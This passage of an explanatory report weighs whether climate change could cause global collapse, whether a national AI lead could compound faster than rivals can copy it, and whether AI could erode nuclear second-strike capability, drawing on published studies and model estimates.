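| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) |

At 2.8°C, the world would be well past the best estimates of the tipping points for both ice sheets. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, and the vulnerable part of West Antarctica holds enough for about three more, which would eventually flood many of the world's largest cities. But even if both melted at the fastest rates in the table, the sea would rise by about 1.4 metres a century. A rich country could build defences and move people at that pace, though many poor ones would struggle. The ice sheets are therefore good evidence of permanent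 harm, but weaker evidence that societies will collapse.

A shutdown of the Atlantic current looks less likely at 2.8°C, but it would be much more dangerous because it could happen within a lifetime. Northern Europe would become colder, and rain would shift away from parts of Africa and Asia where farmers depend on the monsoon. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has estimated that a shutdown, combined with 2.5°C of warming, could roughly halve the land suitable for growing wheat and maize.

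Scientists disagree about how soon the Atlantic current could collapse. The IPCC said in 2021, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists, warned that a collapse could begin below 2°C of warming. It also concluded that warm-water coral reefs have already passed their tipping point, at about 1.2°C. In another 2025 study, Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the current weakened but did not stop completely this century, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout's team looked at model runs that continued past 2100 and found that the current eventually shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs and 37% of the medium ones. These results suggest that the next few decades could decide whether the current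 collapses, even if the collapse happens after 2100.

### Severe harm and failed states

The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That would be about five million deaths over 20 years from these four causes alone, which is less than a hundredth of the 800 million that would count as a global catastrophe. Many more people will lose homes or income. Pakistan's 2025 monsoon floods alone affected more than 6.9 million people.

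It is harder to show that climate change causes states to collapse, because failing states usually have many other problems. A severe drought hit Syria before its civil war began in 2011, and hundreds of thousands of farmers and their families may have moved to the cities. Some researchers think this helped start the war. Others found little evidence that the migrants took part in the early protests, and blame the government's economic policies and repression.

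In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts, including some who had publicly disagreed with each other, how much climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their estimates of climate's share of the risk over the past century ranged from 3 to 20%. They all thought poverty and weak government mattered more, but expected climate's influence to grow as the world warmed. Climate change could therefore plausibly help bring down some fragile states this century, especially those that already struggle to feed people or keep order.

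Global collapse has no historical precedent, but during the droughts of 1876–78 harvests failed on several continents at once. Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere killed perhaps 50 million people, or 3 to 4% of humanity. Government policy made the disaster much worse, since British India kept exporting grain while its people starved. The world is now far richer and can move food much faster, but some countries can't feed themselves without imports and would be in serious trouble if exporters stopped selling.

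### The *Climate Endgame* dispute

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that climate change could cause a global collapse. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of humanity, rather than a tenth, along with severe disruption to systems such as food supply. It argues that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more, although this could plausibly happen this century.

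People who hold this view fear that famine, extreme weather, disease and war would make each other worse, and they don't expect heat alone to cause most of the deaths. For example, heat and drought might ruin harvests in several exporting countries in the same year. Governments would ban food exports, prices would rise and poor importing countries would face riots. Some of those countries' governments might fall or attack their neighbours, and refugees and unpaid debts would spread the crisis to other countries. Regional disasters could therefore add up to a global one, because trade, finance and migration would connect them.

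People who hold this view cite a study of the four countries that export the most maize. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their harvest in the same year is close to zero now, but rises to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. These figures don't account for how farmers might adapt over several decades, such as by planting more heat-tolerant varieties.

Kemp's team also worries about where the heat would be worst. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with high emissions and a large population, about two billion people would live in such places by 2070, including people in two nuclear-armed countries. Climate change could therefore contribute to a nuclear war, and many of the deaths would then result from both.

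Climate change could also make it harder to recover from a different disaster. If governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a war or pandemic could stop the flights. The particles would then fall out within a year or two, and the warming they had offset would return quickly, when societies were least able to cope.

In their reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that scientists neglect them. They noted that IPCC reports often use scenarios with extremely high emissions, which they consider implausible. They also warned that fear of disaster can lead to cruel policies. In the 1960s and 1970s, predictions that overpopulation would cause mass starvation helped persuade several governments to force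 people to be sterilised. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke also scrutinised the claim that the world was on track for as much as 3.9°C of warming by 2100.

Kemp's team answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". They said that counting high-emission scenarios is a poor measure of how much attention researchers give to catastrophe. Researchers can assume a lot of warming and study only its effect on wheat, without asking whether a food crisis might lead to war.

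Burgess and his co-authors have the better argument about emissions, since UNEP's projection of 2.8°C is far below what the highest emissions scenarios imply. Kemp's team is right that studying one harm at a time can miss how harms interact, and that warming above 3°C is still possible if the climate is more sensitive than expected. *Climate Endgame* makes a good case for research into global collapse, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of its routes to collapse is.

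### Why estimates of economic damage differ so much

Economists' estimates of the total harm vary widely. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, estimated in 2016 that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 2%. In 2015 Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated a loss of 23% by 2100 with high emissions. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each extra degree would reduce output by about 12%.

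The difference depends partly on whether warming makes an economy smaller or makes it grow more slowly. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without climate change. If warming takes 2% off its output but doesn't affect growth, it will be 2% smaller in 75 years than it would have been. If warming instead reduces growth to 1.5% a year, it will be 31% smaller. It's hard to tell from the past few decades of data which is right, because growth also varies for many other reasons.

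Researchers also measure temperature differently. Many compare hot and cool years in the same country, while Bilal and Känzig used global temperature, which they think is a better guide to storms and other extreme weather. But there is only one planet to observe, so the effects of other global events can be mistaken for effects of temperature. Estimates also depend on future emissions and how well people adapt, and most leave out tipping points and war.

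The most widely reported recent estimate turned out to contain a serious error. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income by 2050, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. This loss was far higher than almost all other studies had found, as Pielke noted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025). A network of central banks used the study in its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

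Critics then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (2025). Another critic showed that the study had understated its uncertainty. The researchers retracted the study in December 2025 because *Nature* thought the changes were too large for a correction. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the research institute PIK took full responsibility and said the researchers would submit a new version for review.

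The revised analysis puts the loss by 2050 at about 17%, with a likely range of 6 to 31%. The central estimate changed little because the team altered its method as well as correcting the data. Because the result depends so much on the choice of method, it is weak evidence for any particular figure. But other researchers using different data have also found large losses, so the retraction doesn't show that the damage will be small.

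These figures compare the future economy with the richer one that would have existed without climate change, and none of them describes a collapse. If the world economy grew by 2% a year until 2100, it would become about 4.4 times its present size. Losing 23% of that would leave it 3.4 times as big as today, and even losing 62% would leave it 1.7 times as big. But the models assume that growth continues and institutions keep working, so they can't be used to judge whether a collapse is possible.

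### Reasons to expect less than collapse

When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. The projection has since fallen by more than a degree. Electricity from new solar farms costs about 90% less than in 2010, so many countries now build them to save money. UNEP's summary of its *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) says solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies have reduced emissions. But progress has recently been slow. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and the United States has left the Paris agreement.

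AI is adding to electricity demand, but its effect on the climate is still small. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and would use about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this. Generating the electricity for all data centres released about 180 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>, roughly 0.3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, though AI has grown quickly since then. The IEA also thought that existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by about 5% by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That would be several times more than data centres emit, but companies may not adopt them widely, and they may also use AI to extract more oil and gas.

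People can also adapt. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. The country then built shelters, early-warning systems and embankments. When Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, about two million people moved to safety and fewer than 50 Bangladeshis died. Such measures work well against storms that forecasters can predict, but adaptation would help less if harvests failed in several of the world's main farming regions in the same year.

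The recovery of the ozone layer shows that countries can reverse global damage. Ozone loss passed the safe limit in the 1980s and returned within it after governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Climate change is a much harder problem because nearly every part of the economy uses fossil fuels, whereas only a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they soon had substitutes.

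Nobody has identified a direct route from climate change to human extinction. People cannot survive for long when heat and humidity stop their bodies from cooling. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that such conditions would threaten the places where most people now live only after 11 to 12°C of warming. Even then, cooler regions would remain. *Extinction of the human species* adds that scientists have not yet ruled out some extreme possibilities at high temperatures, so the risk isn't zero.

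If danger means permanent loss, the environmental case depends on civilisation collapsing and failing to recover. A nuclear winter would mostly end within about a decade, but some of the extra CO<sub>2</sub> behind climate change would remain for thousands of years. That would make recovery harder, because survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter world with higher seas. But they would probably still have large areas of farmland, and it is hard to see why they could never rebuild.

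### Evidence that would raise or lower the risk

The most encouraging sign would be a clear fall in global emissions over several years, which would make warming above 3°C much less likely. UNEP's 2025 figure is too uncertain to show whether emissions are rising, level or falling. The risk would look higher if land began to absorb much less CO<sub>2</sub>, or if the planet warmed faster than models predict for the gases already in the air.

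Scientists have measured the Atlantic current continuously only since 2004, and that record is too short to separate a long decline from natural swings. Another decade or two of measurements would help, especially if they showed that the current was carrying less salt north. It would help even more if climate models agreed on how much meltwater would stop the current.

The risk of global collapse depends just as much on how governments behave. In 2007–08 several countries restricted rice exports, and the price roughly tripled within months even though the world harvest was good. If harvests failed in two or three major farming regions at once and exporters kept selling, that would be strong evidence that the food system could withstand a much warmer climate. If exporters stopped selling and some importing states collapsed, the routes to global collapse described in *Climate Endgame* would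 look far more plausible.

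## Whether an AI lead grows faster than rivals can copy it

A country that led in AI could use its lead to get further ahead while rivals copied its technology. Whether the lead lasted would depend on whether the country advanced faster than its rivals could copy.

### How a small lead could become a huge one

The clearest argument that a lead would grow is in Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson calls the essay speculative.

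At present, economies grow roughly exponentially, and a big economy doesn't grow faster just because it is big. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. If both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks AGI would change this, because a country could turn its output directly into more workers. A rich country today can build a factory in a few years, but it takes about 20 years to raise a worker. A country with AGI and capable robots could manufacture workers and use what they produced to make more of them. The bigger its economy became, the faster it would grow. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

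He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is an economy's initial size, t is the number of years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. Suppose k is 0.001, one bloc of countries produces 60 units, and the other produces 40. The larger bloc initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

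| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc gains only nine percentage points in the first ten years. By year 15 it is growing 60% a year, and 18 months later it produces almost everything.

The smaller bloc follows the same path 8.3 years later, and this lag stays constant even as the gap in output becomes enormous. ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the leader starts going downhill, the distance to the next rider grows, but the gap in seconds stays the same.

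### Limits on how fast growth can accelerate

Davidson's formula gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the infinity arises because the formula assumes each improvement speeds up growth immediately. In a real feedback loop, each cycle takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It might be months for a better way of training AI models and decades for a new way of making chips.

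One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 rounds a year, and speed can't become infinite however much each round adds.

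Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. He suggests that an intelligence explosion might accelerate for a while, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and then level off near some ceiling. A rival a fixed number of months behind would fall further and further behind in ability during the acceleration. During the steady growth, the ratio between the leader's abilities and the rival's would stop increasing, though it might already be vast. If AI's abilities doubled every month, a rival six months behind would have 1/64 of the leader's. Once the leader reached the ceiling, the rival would catch up in about six months. Even a huge lead could therefore be temporary, which would give the leader a strong reason to use it quickly.

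Ord warns that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. But he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion. Even without an explosion, a lead could matter a lot, because any speed-up in research makes each month of lead more valuable.

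### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

One of several objections Davidson considers to his own argument is that countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger economy in the formula and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country would need more than half of world output, either alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

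Davidson thinks AI might lift the United States past that point alone. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%, so his figure makes sense only if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75. The comparison is weak because, by the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Britain's share was about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so an eightfold rise has to be measured from about 1500, long before steam power. A share of 1% is also much easier to multiply than a share of 25%.

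The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, adds that China needs chips from the American company Nvidia, while Nvidia relies on critical minerals from China. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, but he thinks a leading country might accept that loss if growth was already fast.

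Under his formula, a leader that cut off trade early would take far longer to recover than one that waited. If the larger bloc's output fell from 60 to 20 at the start, it would need 33 years to get back to 60. If it fell from 600 to 200 in year 15, recovery would take just over three years, and if it fell from 6,000 to 2,000, four months. A leader that cut off trade early could also lose its lead altogether if the break hurt it more than its rivals.

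Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Followers can simply copy technologies that the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt what already existed. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 in 2024 made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then copied and improved on American training techniques to build its R1 model. Companies can also train their own models on a rival's output, which AI researchers call distillation. Governments can use spies to steal technology, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

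He adds an economic reason to expect copying. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, who would then make robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made American companies richer, and it might lose the business to China.

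Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies would be most likely to do this, by extending their chip controls to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it. This is a big concession, because it means growth alone would not produce domination. A government would have to protect its lead deliberately, against the interests of many of its own companies, until nobody could catch up.

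The fourth objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 could get together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The first reply is weaker than the second because Japan or France would have to trust the United States not to cut them off once it no longer needed them.

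Davidson makes a separate argument about space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have room to grow far beyond today's world economy. If every country took a share of this energy in proportion to its output, no country's share of world output would change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's energy and keep it after other countries had matched its technology. It could increase its share only if arriving first let it shut out the others, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether it would. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space, though a country this powerful might ignore it. The argument explains how a country could keep a dominant position better than it explains how a country could gain one.

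### A model with three gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models growth and copying together. Its mathematical model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how good each side's AI is | Experience from using AI; AI that helps improve itself | Copying |
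| Deployment: how widely each side uses AI | Better technology | Imitation; saturated markets; a shortage of hardware |
| Hardware: how much equipment each side has to run AI | Investment paid for by higher income | Rivals' investment; the spread of supply chains |

The leader begins with a head start that fades. After that, the yearly change in the technology gap is λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap), where β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. The outcome depends mostly on λ, which combines copying with self-improvement. A technology lead tends to shrink when λ is negative, because copying is stronger, and reinforces itself when λ is positive.

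Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so if λ is positive, the ratio between the leader's AI and the follower's grows faster than exponentially. Suppose the leader's AI is 65% better than the follower's and nothing else affects the gap. If λ is −0.14, the advantage shrinks to 28% after five years. If λ is 0.5, the leader's AI is nine times as good as the follower's after three years and more than 400 times as good after five.

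A lead can also grow when λ is negative. A leader that uses AI more widely learns more about improving it, and better AI then spreads to more uses. Suppose the leads in technology and deployment would each fade by about 20% a year on their own. This loop makes them grow instead if the product of its two feedbacks is more than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.21 would be enough. In the simulations, the leader usually ran short of hardware before the loop had gone far. Its lead then depended on whether its extra income could buy new hardware fast enough.

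Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different random values. The two sides converged in 20 to 24% of runs. The leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. From an equal start, reaching that gap would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma defines as a positive λ.

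He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The most effective policy was "full-stack denial", which combined tight controls on the leader's advanced computing with limits on how fast it could add hardware. Its strongest form prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of the others, though the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. Acting early helped, but even then strong denial worked in only about a quarter of the explosion cases. A much poorer country would also probably struggle to deny computing power to a richer one, unless it controlled something essential, as China does with some minerals.

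### Why these percentages are not probabilities

About half of all the runs ended in a hundredfold gap, but this doesn't mean the real chance is about half. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5% of that range is above zero, most runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs with a negative λ.

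Readers can replace Sytsma's assumption with their own. Someone who thinks a technology lead has a 10% chance of reinforcing itself should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, and someone who thinks the chance is 90% should expect one in about 70%. These figures are rough because the size of λ matters as well as its sign, but they show that the model's estimate of the chance of dominance depends mostly on the assumed chance of self-reinforcement. Sytsma says the results are not forecasts.

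The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on how much of the leader's gain rivals can copy. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, and used a value of four. He assumed that half of this progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after rivals had copied what they could. The quarter is a guess, and people disagree about how large this share would be. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.1.

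Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under its owners' control, and he leaves out alliances and most trade. His strongest result is that an economic lead could compound through investment alone, without an intelligence explosion. It would grow more slowly than with one, and rivals would have a better chance of stopping it.

### How far behind rivals are now

Most measurements of the AI gap compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

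On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates of the lag that are longer for hacking and other cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measured the lag in cyber skills. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated the lag from the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

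| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

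These lags are short by historical standards, but the real ones may be longer, because companies can tune their models to do well on public tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

The lag has stayed fairly stable for years. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been six to 18 months behind, and calls it remarkable that companies with much smaller budgets have kept up so well. This looks like good evidence that copying works, though if progress is accelerating, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability, as it does for the smaller bloc in Davidson's formula.

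METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its early 2025 estimate of about seven months. A model four months ahead of its rival could do tasks about 1.5 times as long at the old rate and about 2.2 times as long at the new one. If the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long. To keep the gap at 1.5 times when the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, followers would have had to cut their lag from four months to about two, and none of the estimates shows them doing so. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3* about an earlier Kimi model, writing that it was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that each month now represented more progress.

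Mozilla, by contrast, calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones. The length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a small difference between trends fitted to a few models is a poor basis for a forecast.

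A gap of 2.2 times in task length is also far from a decisive advantage. Ord warns that this measure covers a fairly narrow set of computer tasks, so a model could become perfect at them and still lack other skills. The country with the best models also may not use them most. CFR cites Microsoft figures that rank the United States 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, this low ranking is a bigger problem for the United States than having a rival three months behind.

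### What the measurements miss

All these estimates compare models that people outside the companies can test, but a company's best model may be unreleased. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave a preview only to selected organisations because it was worried that others would use the model for cyberattacks.

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released four months ago. If the leader had already used its model for research for three months before releasing it, the follower is seven months behind in using such a model for research, which matters most for self-improvement. The public gap could instead overstate the lead if Chinese companies hold back their best models. But if self-improvement began to work very well, a lead would become more valuable, and the leader would have more reason to keep its best model for itself. The public gap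 might then look small just as the real one became large.

A country that copies a rival's model also needs the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, one of the best open models, needs 64 or more AI chips in the set-up that Mozilla lists, so most people who download it can't run it. Governments can easily buy that many chips. But the argument that AI could let one country dominate the world involves running millions of copies at once, and a country that had copied the model couldn't do that without far more chips.

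### Whether a leader would stop others from copying

Davidson's argument depends on a leader being willing to stop its technology from spreading. The United States has tried this since October 2022 by restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Davidson expects this kind of commercial pressure to make a long blockade difficult.

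The US government went further and restricted the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Even America's allies lost access, according to Alberto's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

The episode shows that a government can cut off foreign access to the best AI almost overnight, even when this hurts one of its own leading companies. That makes Davidson's scenario more plausible than it was when he wrote his essay. But the restriction lasted only 19 days, and a country trying to outgrow the world would have to keep its technology to itself for years. The government also seems to have acted out of fear of misuse rather than to gain economic dominance, and a government with that motive may lift its controls once it thinks the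 model is safe.

In the scenario Davidson considers most likely, a bloc of democracies shares advanced AI among its members and denies it to authoritarian countries. But in June the United States denied it to allied democracies too, which counts against this scenario. Governments that saw this happen have a good reason to build their own AI, or to use Chinese models that nobody can switch off.

The controls probably did little to slow China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, announced K3 that July. thezvi thought it was probably about six months behind the best closed models. He also thought Moonshot had trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's models, a method called distillation, but that this was far from the whole explanation for K3's abilities. Blocking access makes distillation harder but doesn't undo what a rival has already learned. If most of a follower's progress comes from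 its own research, a leader can't stop that progress by blocking access to its models. The leader would also have to restrict chips, and the rival could eventually make its own.

### How to find out whether a lead compounds

The most useful evidence would be a comparison that included unreleased models. Companies could tell a trusted evaluator how their best internal models performed and when they finished training them. If the lag between American and Chinese companies stayed at a few months while progress accelerated, the gap in ability would be growing, but rivals could still follow. A lag that grew from four months to eight and then to 16 would be much stronger evidence that the lead was growing faster than rivals could copy it.

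A long period in which American companies withheld their best models would test how much followers depend on copying. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate for a year, Davidson's condition would look very hard to meet. If they slowed sharply, a determined leader might be able to meet it.

Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long it takes them to train a better model. A fall from months to weeks would be a warning that progress could accelerate much further. If the time stopped falling, a long acceleration would be less likely. But he also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on whether the feedback stays strong at levels of ability that nobody has reached.

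National output would be the easiest thing to measure but probably the least helpful. In the example with two blocs, the larger one's share rises only from 60% to 63% in the first five years, a change that ordinary recessions could produce. Its rivals might see nothing alarming in the economic statistics until a few years before they could no longer compete.

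## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate

Even a country that produced almost everything in the world would not control a rival that could destroy its cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a poor country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one.

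The threat of retaliation protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They think a country that lost the race to AGI might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory, so the winner would be the strongest power but would not rule the world.

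To dominate the world, a country would probably have to take away its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to do this: destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the command network that would order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in reply.

### Destroying the weapons

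Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, but a country that detects an attack may launch the missiles in its silos before they are hit. Submarines and mobile launchers (large trucks that carry missiles) survive by hiding.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by controlling large fleets of underwater drones. Winter-Levy thinks covering tens of millions of square miles of ocean would take an enormous number of drones and sensors, some in waters that the rival's navy patrols. The rival could also jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain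 reliable for at least another 20 years.

Submarines have been easier to find at some times than at others. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. It never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once, and the Soviet Union later built quieter submarines.

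AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them much faster, which would shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. Defenders could respond without advanced AI by hanging nets over roads, building decoy launchers or driving the real ones faster. However, a decoy that fools a human analyst might not fool an AI system that has compared millions of images.

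AI can also help the side hiding its weapons. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests that underwater drones could imitate submarines and that AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite data. Decoys still work well in war. In Ukraine, both sides use dummy weapons that look like real ones to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

The search would be much easier in a surprise attack. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime, so an attacker would only have to find the few submarines at sea. A government that feared such an attack could keep more of its launchers and submarines on the move, but this would be expensive and increase the risk of accidents.

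### Disabling the command network

A government can't retaliate with its missiles if it can't order anyone to fire them. The American nuclear command network includes more than 150 systems, such as warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess. AI is good at finding flaws in software, but the networks are so secret that outsiders can't tell how many flaws remain.

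Governments can protect nuclear command networks by disconnecting them from the internet and keeping backups that use different software and radio frequencies. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. An intruder would probably have to stay in the network undetected for a long time, and a government that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

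A successful cyberattack would probably disable the network only temporarily. Fearon says the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that would allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. A cyberattack might therefore give an attacker more time to destroy the weapons, but it is unlikely to be enough without the other two methods.

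### Shooting down the missiles

A missile defence system has to detect a launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour. AI could help predict the missiles' paths, distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles. But the retaliating country can launch many missiles at once and add decoys, which cost much less than interceptors.

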